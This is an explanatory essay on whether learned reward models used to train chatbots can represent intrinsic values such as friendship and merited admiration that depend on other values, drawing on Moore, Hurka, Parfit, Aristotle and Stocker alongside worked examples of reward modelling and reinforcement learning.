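# Whether Learned Reward Can Capture Intrinsic Values That Depend on Other Values

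## What are complex intrinsic values, and what is a learned reward?

Relief from pain is good whatever else is true of the person who feels it, but admiration for a scientific discovery is worth having only if the discovery is real and the person admired made it. If the data were fake or a colleague did the work, the admiration may feel just as pleasant, but it isn't worth having. Friendship likewise depends on goodwill and honesty between the friends.

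The difference matters in practice for artificial intelligence. Chatbot developers shape how their systems answer partly by using a learned reward, a number that a neural network trained on human judgments produces to represent how good an answer is. Whether such a number can capture a value that depends on other values is a question about both value and machine learning, and the two fields use some of the same words for different things.

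### Intrinsic, instrumental, simple and complex value

An *intrinsic value* is something that people value for its own sake. An *instrumental value* is something they value because it leads to something else of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that their needs be met, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. At some point there is no further answer, and the last thing named is good in its own right. One thing can have both kinds of value, as health does for someone who enjoys being well and also needs to be well to work.

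Philosophers disagree about how strictly to define "intrinsic". Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value* describes a proposal to separate two ideas. A thing has intrinsic value if its value depends only on its internal properties, and *final* value if it is valuable as an end. In Shelly Kagan's example, the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be valuable for its own sake, but its importance comes from its history, not its ink or metal. Merited admiration raises the same issue, because its merit depends on whether the discovery was real, which is not internal to the admiration. *Value Theory*, Hurka's 2014 survey of the field, uses a looser definition that lets intrinsic value depend on a thing's relations. Hurka argues that the choice makes no substantive difference, since any claim made with one definition has a counterpart in the other. Below,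 "intrinsic" has the looser sense, which includes what others call final value.

A *simple value* is an intrinsic value that can be present without any other value being present. The usual candidate is freedom from pain. A *complex value*, such as friendship or merited admiration, is an intrinsic value that exists only if certain other values are present. Pleasure is a more contested candidate for a simple value than freedom from pain. Hurka discusses the claim, which he traces to Immanuel Kant, that pleasure is good only when a morally virtuous person feels it, which would make pleasure a complex value. It is harder to argue that the badness of pain depends on other values. Hurka argues that even when a wrongdoer deserves to suffer, the suffering remains bad as pain, which is why the fitting response to just punishment is sombre.

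### Three meanings of "complex"

Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on what people want, often describe human values as complex. They usually mean that people have many values or that these values take a long time to describe, and either can be true even if no value depends on another.

The argument that people have many intrinsic values often starts from a list that the philosopher William Frankena published in 1973. It includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, friendship, freedom, adventure and esteem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it among the most comprehensive proposed. *Complexity of value*, a reference entry by the alignment theorist Yudkowsky last revised in 2016, uses the list to argue that many human values do not reduce to one another. It tests whether people want freedom only because it makes them happy by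 considering other routes to happiness. A weak agent that cared only about happiness might give people a little more freedom, but a powerful one would find something more efficient, such as a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, and would no longer provide freedom. If that outcome lacks something people want, then freedom was more than a means to happiness. An older entry, the LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, adds an evolutionary reason to expect many values. Natural selection turned many separate pressures into separate drives, which need not share a common core.

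Complexity can also mean description length, measured by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Yudkowsky argues that any program specifying what people want from an advanced AI would have to be long, and that no elegant principle would shorten it much. He contrasts this with the pursuit of truth, where a few rules, such as preferring simpler hypotheses and updating on evidence, work for both finding fruit trees and predicting the motion of planets. He also argues that value is fragile. If a full specification of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, a version missing 50 of them might secure none of the value rather than 95 percent of it, for instance because the missing bytes required that someone be conscious to enjoy the result. The byte counts are illustrative, and the entry offers no measurements to support them.

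The remaining meaning, dependence, is the one at issue here. A value is complex in this sense if it exists only where other values do. Dependence can occur without the other two kinds of complexity. Kant's claim about pleasure involves only two goods, and once both are defined, stating the dependence takes only one more clause. The other two kinds can also occur without dependence. A person could have fifty intrinsic values that can each stand alone, or could be soothed by a particular family of sounds that would take pages to specify but requires no other value. Frankena's list does not distinguish these cases, because it places pleasure, friendship and esteem side by side without indicating that esteem may require something worth esteeming.

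Some examples fit both meanings of "complex". Yudkowsky imagines a programmer trying to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe filled with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human in a perfect simulation. The programmer then has to explain that apparent relationships should be real ones. Yudkowsky offers the exchange as evidence that the specification is long. It is equally an example of one value depending on another, since under the last correction the happiness people take in each other's company counts in full only if the relationship is real.

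There seems to be no standard pair of terms for values that stand alone and values that depend on others. Hurka writes of "conditional" goodness in cases like Kant's. He calls virtues "higher-level" goods because a virtue such as benevolence consists in caring about some other good, such as another person's pleasure. He also describes theories on which two things have significant value only in combination, such as John Stuart Mill's view that reading poetry and taking pleasure in it each have little value without the other. G. E. Moore's "organic unities", wholes whose value differs from the sum of their parts' values, are a related idea. Hurka applies the word "simple" to pleasures. A simple pleasure is an unstructured sensation like a taste, unlike being pleased that a friend got a promotion.

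### Constitutive and instrumental dependence

One value can depend on another in more than one way, and the differences matter for what a machine could learn. *Instrumental dependence* holds when something is good because of what it brings about. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who wants a vaccination because she does not want the flu. He proposes a formula for the total value V of an outcome *o* to a person:

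V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the value the outcome has in itself, and each Impact term is the difference the person believes *o* makes to the expected value of some further outcome xᵢ. Suppose Miriam gives the flu a value of −100 and its absence a value of 0, and vaccination cuts her risk from 15 percent to 5 percent. Being vaccinated has no value for her in itself, so r(o) is 0. Its impact is −5 − (−15), so the vaccination is worth 10. If she were already immune, it would be worth 0.

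*Constitutive dependence* holds when one value is part of what makes something a case of another. The discovery's worth is part of what makes admiration for it merited. It is not an effect of the admiration, and it need not be a cause, since a successful fraud attracts admiration too. A useful check is whether a substitute would do. If a nasal spray protected Miriam equally well, she would lose nothing by skipping the injection. But nothing can substitute for the discovery's being real, because without that the scientist would have a different kind of admiration.

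The German philosopher Hartmann made a similar distinction in *Moral Values*, where he studied how moral values rest on other goods. He asked in what way an honest man would be superior to a thief if the stolen things had no worth. Honesty about property presupposes that property has some worth, although the moral worth of an honest act does not depend on the price of the goods. Hartmann contrasted this with the way cultural life rests on biological life. People must be alive to write symphonies, but there the lower good serves as a means or a building-stone, so it must exist but need not be valuable. Honesty requires the goods to have value, a relation he called "constitutional". Three relations are therefore easy to confuse: a means to something valuable, a causal precondition of it, and a value that forms part of it.

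The distinction also limits a prominent reply to the thesis that human values are complex. De Font-Reaulx argues that the thesis is false because values form a predictable structure. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, since a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone cares about. An AI that modelled such links could infer countless preferences that nobody had shown it. The argument is persuasive for instrumental values, which make up much of what people want from day to day. It is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky, whose claim concerns what people want for its own sake, because the formula still needs an r(o) for each of those things. The links in de Font-Reaulx's model are also causal, so they can show that a scientist wants admiration because it brings research grants, but they do not explain why the admiration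 would be hollow if the discovery were a fraud.

### From reward function to reward model

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an agent, such as a robot or a program, by giving it numbers in response to what it does. The *reward function* is the rule that produces the numbers. It assigns one to each state, action or history (a whole sequence of states and actions), and training alters the agent so as to increase the sum of rewards it can expect. The *value function* is the expected sum of future reward from a given state:

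V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E means the average over what may happen from state *s* onward, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A mouse in a later talk by the same philosopher, de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, shows how the two functions differ. The mouse hears a sound and then receives cheese, which carries a reward of 1. A common learning rule compares what the mouse expected with what it found:

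δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

At first the sound predicts nothing, so V(s) is 0. If no further reward follows the cheese, V(s′) is also 0, and the error δ is 1. The rule adds the error to the old estimate, so the sound now has a value of 1, and next time the error is 0. (Working systems usually add only a fraction of the error at each step.) The sound has acquired value by predicting the reward that comes with the cheese. "Value" in this technical sense is a forecast of reward, whether or not the reward went to anything good.

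For some tasks, such as keeping a building at 20 degrees, a programmer can write the reward function by hand, because the reward can be calculated from a thermometer reading. Nobody has a comparable rule for judging whether a reply is honest and considerate when someone asks what is wrong with their work. Developers of language models therefore train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people would prefer.

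The data are comparisons. The language model produces two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same request, and a person picks the better one. After many such choices, the developers fit a network *r* that gives every answer a score. The link between scores and choices is usually a formula named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, the statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

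The function σ turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a student asks for comments on a proof. One answer praises the proof and scores 2.0, and the other points out a gap and scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people would choose the praise about 82% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable, typically by reducing a penalty of −log P for the answer the person chose. If the person chose the praise, the penalty is about 0.20. If they chose the criticism, it is about 1.70, and the adjustment pushes the two scores toward each other.

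Only the difference between the two scores affects the probability. Adding 10 to both leaves it at 0.82, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. A comparison also records which answer someone chose, but not why. The student's proof may have deserved the praise, or the person choosing may have missed the gap. De Font-Reaulx makes a related complaint about methods that infer a reward function from behaviour. If Miriam accepts a vaccine, such a method may treat being vaccinated as rewarding in itself. Strictly, he argues, these methods recover people's preferences, which already combine what they want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. A reward model fitted to choices combines them too, even though its output is called "reward".

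In the last stage, the developers use the scores to train the *policy*, the rule by which an agent picks its actions. In this case the policy is the language model itself. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common version maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the request and y the answer. The KL term measures how far the policy π has moved from the model π₀ with which training began, and β sets the price of moving. This whole procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, although at this stage no person needs to read most of the answers.

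The score then serves as an *observable proxy*, a measurable sign used in place of a value. A sign of a good thing need not be a means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a medical test, where a favourable result is good news because it indicates health but does nothing to make the patient healthy. With complex values, the sign can be present when the value is entirely absent. Hurka describes a man who wants his co-workers' respect and enjoys believing he has it, while they ridicule him behind his back. Everything he could report would be the same if they did respect him.

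### Three parts of the question

Whether learned reward can capture complex intrinsic values depends on three questions, and a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next. The first is whether any reward function ranks outcomes correctly when the value of one thing depends on the presence of another. The second is whether such a function can be learned, since human choices and ratings might fit it and a cruder function equally well. The third is whether a reward model that accurately predicts human choices on ordinary answers still tracks the value once a policy is trained to produce answers that score highly, because it may not.

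## How can one value be built out of others?

A reward function can rank outcomes correctly only if a correct ranking exists. For complex values, that ranking depends on how the worth of a combination relates to the worth of its parts. Philosophers have proposed several such relations, some of which produce different rankings, while others produce the same totals in different ways.

### Moore's organic unities

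The modern debate starts with the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore (1903). In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he warned readers not to assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole "organic" when the two differ, and later writers call such wholes *organic unities*.

Moore's example is a person's consciousness of a beautiful object. This whole has two parts, the object and the consciousness. Moore wrote that a beautiful object nobody perceives has comparatively little value, and many people would say it has none. Consciousness by itself does not seem to be worth much either, since people are conscious of something at every waking moment and much of that has little value. Yet consciousness of a beautiful object is very good, so the value of the whole is greater than the sum of the values of its parts.

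Moore argued that awareness of an object can have little value even when the object is almost perfectly neutral, with no defect to lower the total. This was his answer to the objection that awareness is worth a great deal and dull objects reduce the value of the whole. In the last chapter of the book he added requirements for the whole. The person must also respond with a suitable emotion, perceive the qualities that make the object beautiful and, for the greatest value, be right that the object exists. He thought a universe of people enjoying permanent illusions would be greatly inferior to one in which the things they enjoyed were real.

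Moore also distinguished a part from a means, which matches the earlier distinction between constitutive and instrumental dependence. Although a valuable whole cannot exist without its parts, he denied that a part gains value from belonging to it, just as a stone does not become two by belonging to a pair. Strictly, then, it is a mistake to say that awareness has great value "as part of" the experience, because that value belongs to the whole experience.

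Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, works through the arithmetic with a nastier example, in which John is pleased at Mary's pain. Moore distinguished the value something has "on the whole" from the value it has "as a whole":

value on the whole = value as a whole + sum of the values of the parts

Suppose John's pleasure is worth +5 in itself, and his being pleased at Mary's pain is worth −10. The combination must then add −15 as a whole, because −15 + 5 = −10. Zimmerman admits that he made the numbers up, but they illustrate Moore's view, in which the pleasure keeps its +5 and a separate negative amount outweighs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* explains that Moore needed this separate amount because he thought that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal nature, so a pleasure cannot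 lose value because of its surroundings.

### Can a part change its value?

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the Kantian tradition, rejected that assumption in "Two Distinctions in Goodness" (1983). She separated final value from intrinsic value in the strict sense, so that something can be valuable as an end even if its value depends on conditions outside it. One of her examples, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which she thinks can be good for its own sake. Another claim of the same form is that pleasure is good only when a virtuous person feels it.

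In *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (1998), Hurka treats Korsgaard as defending a "conditionality" interpretation of Moore's principle. On this interpretation, parts can change their values when they enter a whole, so the whole needs no extra value of its own. John's pleasure is itself worth −10 in its setting, rather than +5 offset by a separate −15, although the same amount of pleasure in a friend's good news might be worth +5.

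Jonathan Dancy takes a more radical view of context, arguing in *Are there organic unities?* (2003) that even intrinsic value can vary from one setting to another. He bases the argument on a link between values and reasons, which Moore's own example can illustrate. Suppose awareness alone is worthless. A gallery visitor still has a reason to stay alert in front of the paintings, and if reasons to preserve a thing go with its value, it seems odd to say that the visitor's awareness has none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Dancy thinks a thing's value can even switch from good to bad, and that the features that determine it may be too open-ended for any general rule. This open-endedness would be the most troubling part for a programmer, who could check a conditional value with three known conditions in three tests, but couldn't be sure any finite set of tests was enough if the list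 of relevant conditions had no end.

Campbell Brown's *Two kinds of holism about values* (2007) makes the disagreement easier to see by separating two assumptions:

- *Additivism*: the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts.
- *Invariabilism*: a part has the same value in every whole.

Additivism and invariabilism together imply *atomism*, the view that each part always adds the same fixed amount. Brown regards atomism as absurd, so one of the two assumptions must be rejected. Moore rejects additivism, while Dancy rejects invariabilism. Brown sides with Moore, partly because variable values multiply the number of values unnecessarily. He also argues that Moore's view preserves a necessary connection between values and reasons that Dancy himself accepts. Both sides therefore appeal to reasons, but they disagree about whether a reason to preserve a part must come from the part's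 own value or can come from the whole.

The main result of *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* is that the holistic and conditional interpretations can always yield the same conclusions about overall value, so for many purposes the choice between them makes no difference.

### Parfit's combined view, in numbers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit suggested that hedonists and objective list theorists each "saw only half of the truth". Hedonists think that a good life consists of pleasure, while objective list theorists think that things such as knowledge and love are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. He proposed that what is good for someone might be to have knowledge, rational activity, mutual love and awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them. Having these things without wanting them, or wanting them without having them, might have little or no value. *On 'Hybrid'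 Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka 2019) quotes and criticises this suggestion.

Suppose two people count blades of grass, which is a worthless activity, and two read poetry, which is a worthwhile one. In each pair, one person enjoys the activity and the other is bored. Let *e* be 1 if the person enjoys the activity and 0 if not, and let *w* be 1 if the activity is worthwhile and 0 if not. The numbers below are invented, and all three accounts give 10 to the person who enjoys reading poetry.

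| Case | Additive: 5e + 5w | Conditional: each part is worth 5, but only with the other | Organic: e + w + 8ew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts grass, bored | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counts grass, enjoys it | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Reads poetry, bored | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Reads poetry, enjoys it | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 1 + 1 + 8 = 10 |

On the additive account, the contented grass-counter has half the value that the happy reader has. The other two accounts give him little or nothing, as Parfit suggested. They differ slightly because the phrase "little or no value" allows both 0 and 1. A conditional account could match the organic column exactly by making each part worth 1 alone and 5 when both are present. The totals would then be 0, 1, 1 and 10 on both accounts, which illustrates Hurka's result. The accounts would still disagree about the reader's enjoyment, which would be worth 5 on the conditional account and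 1 on the organic account, where the combination adds the other 8. Anyone who scores enjoyment and activity separately would therefore have to choose between the accounts, even though their totals are the same.

Hurka calls a view "radical" if it gives the separate parts no value and "moderate" if it gives them some. The philosopher Susan Wolf holds a moderate view about meaning in life, which she thinks requires active engagement in projects of worth. The two parts can also differ in value. On a view that Kagan sometimes suggests, enjoyment has a little value by itself and worthwhile activity has none, so the scores might be 0 for neither, 1 for enjoyment alone, 0 for worthwhile activity alone and 10 for both.

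*e* is harder to define than the table suggests. Hurka imagines someone who reads poetry without enjoying it while taking pleasure in a piece of chocolate. This person has both pleasure and a worthwhile activity, but the combination has no special value. A program that checked separately for pleasure and for poetry would wrongly award the 8 extra points. The person must take pleasure *in the reading*, for its own sake or for what makes it worthwhile, and not only because the poem will impress a potential sexual partner. Hurka concludes that, on Parfit's view, hedonists did not see even half of the truth. They valued pleasure for how it feels, whereas the combined view requires pleasure that fits its object.

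Hurka then questions whether the parts have so little value on their own. Suppose Picasso painted only for money, would have counted blades of grass if that had paid better, and had a life full of other pleasures. The radical view implies that his painting added no more to his life than counting grass would have done, which Hurka finds hard to accept. He makes a similar point about the pleasure Aristotle may have taken in believing he knew the laws of motion. Aristotle's physics was largely false, so he lacked this knowledge, but Hurka thinks his pleasure was still significantly good because it was a fitting response to what he believed.

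If both judgments are right, the argument for an organic bonus is weaker. If excellent work done without any love for it is worth 5, and a fitting pleasure whose object doesn't exist is also worth 5, they add up to 10 and leave nothing for the combination to add. Hurka accepts that there may still be a bonus, but he doubts that anyone can tell whether the incomplete cases fall short because they lack the bonus or only because they lack a part. But he has changed what counts as a part. In the table, "enjoyment alone" meant enjoying something worthless, while in Aristotle's case it means enjoying something worthwhile that isn't there. A person can consistently give 0 to the grass-counter's enjoyment and 5 to Aristotle's.

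### Hurka's recursive account

Hurka needs a reason to think that a fitting pleasure has value of its own, and his earlier book *Virtue, vice and value* (2001) offers one. The book develops an account of virtue that Brentano, Moore, Rashdall and Ross had also accepted. According to Um (2023), the account's central claim is that if something is intrinsically good, then loving it for itself is also intrinsically good, where "loving" covers desiring it, pursuing it and taking pleasure in it. If something is intrinsically evil, then hating it for itself is good.

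The account is *recursive*, which means that its results can go back in as new inputs. Recursion needs a starting point. *Virtue as Loving the Good*, a still earlier paper by Hurka, discusses an argument by the nineteenth-century hedonist Henry Sidgwick that shows why. If virtue is a disposition to act rightly, and people identify right acts by the good those acts promote, then virtue cannot be the only good, because something else must be there to promote. Hiller (2012), in *The Unusual Logic of Hurka’s Recursive Account*, lays out a simplified version with two starting rules and four recursive ones:

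- Pleasure is good.
- Pain is evil.
- Pleasure about something good is good.
- Pleasure about something evil is evil.
- Pain about something good is evil.
- Pain about something evil is good.

When John takes pleasure in Mary's pain, the rules count her pain as evil because all pain is, and his attitude as evil because he is pleased about something evil. But his state is also a pleasure, so the starting rule makes it good to that extent. Whether it is evil on balance depends on the amounts. With Zimmerman's figures, the pleasure contributes +5 and the malice −15, for a total of −10.

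Because John's gloating has a value, someone else's attitude toward it can have a value too. A bystander who enjoys the gloating is pleased about something evil, so that pleasure is also evil. If another bystander is pained by the gloating, the pain is good as a response to evil but bad because it is pain. The same rules apply to a fourth person's response to either bystander, and so on without limit.

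Some readers find it odd that one state, such as sympathetic pain, can be both good and evil. Hurka replies that people sometimes hide their troubles to spare their friends the pain of sympathising. If that pain were simply good, people would have a reason to tell everyone their troubles. Hiller calls this a nice argument.

Hurka argues that John's malice is just as bad if he only believes he has hurt Mary, and that the situation is less bad only because it contains no suffering. If Mary's pain has a value of −20 and John's malice −10, the total is −30 when she suffers and −10 when he only imagines it. Whether his belief is true makes no further difference to the total. Hurka likewise holds that when people take pleasure in what they reasonably but wrongly believe is someone else's happiness, their pleasure is benevolent and significantly good.

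The value of benevolent pleasure depends on happiness *being good*, since otherwise being pleased by it would not be admirable. On Hurka's account, however, this value does not depend on the other person *being happy*. Moore gave truth more weight when he ranked the universe of illusions so low. Hurka's account therefore allows for goods that depend on other values more weakly than complex values do.

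The recursive rules also don't cover indifference. A person who feels nothing about Mary's pain has neither a pleasure nor a pain to evaluate. Hurka (2001), in *Vices as Higher-level Evils*, puts callousness in a separate category, the vices of indifference, and reserves the term "pure vices" for attitudes such as malice. *Evil Achievements and the Principle of Recursion* (2013) raises a different problem. If pursuing an evil is evil, it is hard to explain why an achievement with an evil goal, such as a brilliantly planned theft, seems to have some value as an achievement. Part of an achievement's value comes from the pursuit, which the recursive principle counts as evil in this case.

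### A circularity argument against conditional value

Hurka used his account to argue against the conditional view. As Hiller explains, someone who thinks malicious pleasure is not good in any way has to change the first rule to something like "pleasure is good unless it is about something evil". To apply the new rule, we have to know which things are evil. But some things are evil only because of their relation to something good, and pleasure is one of the goods the rule was meant to identify.

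In Hurka's example, A feels pleasure, B is envious and pained by A's pleasure, and C is a sadist who enjoys B's pain. Whether C's pleasure is about something evil depends on whether B's pain is an evil response to a good, which in turn depends on whether A's pleasure is good. The rule about pleasure cannot determine that until the rules about evil have been applied.

Hiller replies that Hurka created a problem for the conditional view by starting with all pleasures. The account can instead start with pleasures that aren't about anything, such as the taste of chocolate, or that are about something neutral. If A's pleasure is of this kind, it is good, so B's pain at it is evil, and so is C's pleasure in B's pain. Each value is calculated from the one before it, so the account isn't circular. It would be circular only if A's pleasure were itself about B's pain or C's pleasure, which Hiller considers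 practically impossible.

His reply seems to work for the sadist. Loops seem harder to rule out in affection, where each of two people may be glad that the other is glad. A program that followed the recursive rules literally could loop forever without returning a number, unless its designer specified where to start.

### The hedonist reply

Hedonists deny that there is any dependence to explain. They hold that only pleasure is intrinsically good and only pain intrinsically bad, a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia traces from Epicurus to Jeremy Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that people condemn pleasures such as food, drink and sex only for their consequences, such as later pain. A hedonist can say the same about John, and so explain the apparent constitutive dependence as cause and effect. His pleasure is good, Mary's pain is bad, and a man who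 enjoys other people's pain is likely to cause more of it.

Zimmerman describes a version of hedonism in which a pleasure's value is its duration multiplied by its intensity. If John's pleasure has a duration of 10 and an intensity of 5, it is worth +50, even if its object is Mary's pain. A scorer would measure both for each experience, multiply them, and add up the results. Intensity would be hard to measure, but the scorer wouldn't need to know what a pleasure was about or whether its object was real.

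According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Moore objected that hedonists must prefer a world containing only pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure that also contains knowledge, love, enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities. He found that absurd. A hedonist can accept the conclusion and explain why it seems wrong: in ordinary life, love and knowledge are such reliable sources of pleasure that people struggle to imagine doing well without them. The argument then depends on whether readers still object after setting those effects aside. Many philosophers do, and hedonism has been a minority position among those who have written about intrinsic value.

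### The Moorean reply

Some of Moore's followers accept that malicious pleasure is bad but deny that any value depends on its context. They argue that it seems to only because people describe the thing that has value too briefly. *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness* (Tucker, 2017) defends the view that only finely specified things, such as states of affairs, have intrinsic value, and that each has its value essentially. On this view, John's being pleased at Mary's pain and his being pleased at her recovery are two different states, each with a fixed value, rather than one pleasure whose value changes with its setting. W. D. Ross's approach treats Korsgaard's frying pan similarly. Any intrinsic value belongs to the fact that the pan plays a certain role in people's lives, and the pan has value only through its relation to that fact.

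Zimmerman goes further and argues that the state of John's being pleased, with nothing said about what pleases him, has no intrinsic value, not even a value of zero. The description fits innocent and malicious pleasures equally well, so it is too thin to be judged good, bad or neutral. If that is right, the −10 for John's malicious pleasure does not include +5 for the pleasure itself, and Moore's −15 is no longer needed to reach the total. In support, Zimmerman says he can find nothing to celebrate when John gloats.

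The philosopher Noah Lemos objects that it is better for John to be pleased than for Jane to be in pain, even when we know nothing more about either of them, so these thin states must have some value. Zimmerman answers that people prefer one to the other for the sake of the fuller states behind them. He has more trouble with compassion. When Jane is pained at Mary's pain, her response may be good, but he concedes that the pain in it seems bad, so the value of a part appears to conflict with that of the whole. He suggests that another part, Jane's experiencing an appropriate emotion, may balance the pain. He acknowledges that he has no argument for this, but he sees no good reason to reject it.

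Anyone who writes a score on the Moorean plan has to attach numbers to full descriptions. If a program that followed Zimmerman received only the information that John is pleased, without what pleased him, it would have to return no answer and request that detail. Returning 0 would wrongly count the pleasure as neutral. The four cases in the table would become four separate states, each with its own number. Each state's value would stay fixed, but its description would have to include the same details that a conditional account lists as conditions, so the designer would still have to know which details to include.

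Full descriptions also risk counting the same thing more than once. John may be pleased at Mary's pain while sitting and smoking a cigar. His being pleased at her pain is worth −10, and so is his being pleased at her pain while sitting. Both states are part of the full description, so adding their values gives −20 for one episode of malice. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a similar example with three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30. Their total should be 60, but it comes to 180 if the scorer also adds the value of each pair.

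The usual remedy is to add only *basic* values. Zimmerman defines a state as having basic value if it has value and none of its smaller parts does. John's being pleased at Mary's pain would qualify, and the chair and the cigar would add nothing. The values of basic states can then be added together, but the value of each one isn't a sum of the values of its parts. If a value is too vague for one number, as the badness of a pleasure in some half-imagined pain may be, he suggests using a range. A state worth between −12 and −8 and another worth between 3 and 5 would together be worth between −9 and −3. Lemos doubts that anyone could assign such ranges accurately, and Zimmerman agrees that it isn't clear how.

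Zimmerman wonders whether the dispute about organic unities matters much, since both sides usually agree about how good the wholes are, and the practical consequences follow from that. The dispute does seem to matter little for a score that reports only totals. Hedonism is an exception because it changes the totals. If one person enjoys counting blades of grass as much as another enjoys reading a poem, a hedonist has to give both the same score.

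## What do friendship and merited admiration require?

Scoring these values requires knowing which parts must be present, whichever account of how the parts combine is right. Friendship and merited admiration have more parts than the enjoyment of a poem, and some of them are hard to observe from the outside.

### Goodwill that both friends know about

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defined friends as people who wish each other good for the other's sake and recognise each other's goodwill. Loving wine isn't friendship, because wine can't love people back, and they wish it well only in the sense of hoping that it keeps until they drink it. If only one person wishes the other good, Aristotle called it goodwill rather than friendship. Two strangers who have heard good things about each other may each hope that the other does well, but they can't be friends unless each knows of the other's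 goodwill.

For two people, Ana and Ben, the definition therefore has four parts. Ana wishes Ben well for his sake, Ben wishes Ana well for hers, Ana knows about Ben's goodwill, and Ben knows about Ana's. Knowing requires more than believing. If Ben only pretends to care, Ana may be completely confident of his goodwill, but she can't know about it because it doesn't exist. This is one reason friendship needs honesty. Ben can keep a surprise party secret without harming the friendship, but if he fakes his goodwill, the friendship lacks part of what it consists of.

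Aristotle thought that people love what is useful, pleasant or good. Standard Ebooks' *Friendship or Love*, a translation of his eighth book, describes a kind of friendship for each. Some people value a witty companion for the fun he provides, and others value an associate for the profit. These friendships end when the fun or profit does, because that was what the friends loved. Aristotle still called them friendships because they resemble the real thing, but he reserved the strict sense of the word for good people who love each other for their characters. Such friends also find each other useful and pleasant.

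He added that friendship takes time. According to a proverb of his day, people can't know one another until they have eaten the proper amount of salt together, and he thought that those who quickly start treating each other as friends only wish to be friends. Friends also spend time together. Distance, like sleep, stops friends from acting on their friendship but doesn't end it, though a very long absence may.

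Later philosophers have kept much of Aristotle's account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the recurring themes in accounts of friendship are mutual caring, intimacy and shared activity, and nearly every account requires friends to care about each other for the other's sake. Aristotle's emphasis on virtue is more controversial. In *Vices of Friendship*, Pismenny and Brogaard deny that friendship must help to develop the friends' virtue, and argue that even a deep and intimate friendship can be morally bad. Two burglars who would go to prison for each other seem to be friends despite their crimes.

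It is less clear whether a shared past is part of friendship or only a means to it. Aristotle's proverb suggests that it is a means, since people need time to find out what someone is like. If so, a faster way of finding out would do just as well. *Ah Motiva 2*, tsvibt's essay on the idea of values in AI alignment, gives a reason to think the past is more than a means. Someone notices a friend across the street sooner than they would notice an acquaintance, and some of their skills and habits work properly only when the friend is there. tsvibt asks what would remain of the friendship if a person lost every memory and expectation about the friend. They might feel a moment of warmth on seeing the friend, but it would probably fade, because the old habits of being together would be gone. On this view, a friendship consists partly of what a shared past has left in two people, so no single feeling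 or belief contains it.

### Can someone act for the sake of friendship?

Suppose someone understands all this, concludes that friendship is one of the best things in life, and sets out to get it. Michael Stocker argued in "The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories" (1976) that this person is likely to miss it. In his best-known example, which also appears in a French translation (Stocker 2008, *La schizophrénie des théories éthiques contemporaines*), a patient is recovering from a long illness in hospital, bored and restless, when a friend crosses town to visit him again. The patient thanks him warmly. The visitor replies that he always tries to do his duty, which the patient at first takes for modesty. As they talk, the patient realizes that the visitor means it literally. He came because he thought he ought to, or perhaps because he knew nobody who needed cheering up more and would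 be easier to cheer.

The patient received the same visit that someone with affection for him would have made. Stocker thinks something is still missing, because the patient himself was not the reason for the visit. He contrasts the visit with changing a flat tyre, where motives matter little to getting the car back on the road, and with feeding the sick, which a person can do well from almost any motive. In love and friendship, the motive is part of what has value. Wolf (2007) makes the more general point that explanations in terms of self-interest and duty leave out many of the reasons that shape people's lives.

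Stocker starts with egoists who care only about their own pleasure. They can have long conversations and good meals with other people and watch interesting films, but they can't love anyone as long as pleasure is their final aim. To them, other people are replaceable by anything else that produces the same pleasure.

Valuing friendship itself doesn't obviously solve the problem. Moore counted personal affection among the greatest goods, and he thought that people should produce as much good as possible. Stocker imagines someone who adopts this as a motive. If Ana keeps up her friendship with Ben for the sake of *the good*, she has no commitment to friendship in particular, and might do as well to ski or write poetry. If she does it for the sake of *the good of friendship*, anyone who offered as much of that good would do as well as Ben. If she says that only this friendship with Ben will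 do, she is no longer aiming at the most good. Stocker concludes that a person who aims at love in general, even as exemplified by a particular person, leaves out the beloved. He adds that someone who kept checking whether a relationship with another person would be better would have misunderstood what it is to value love.

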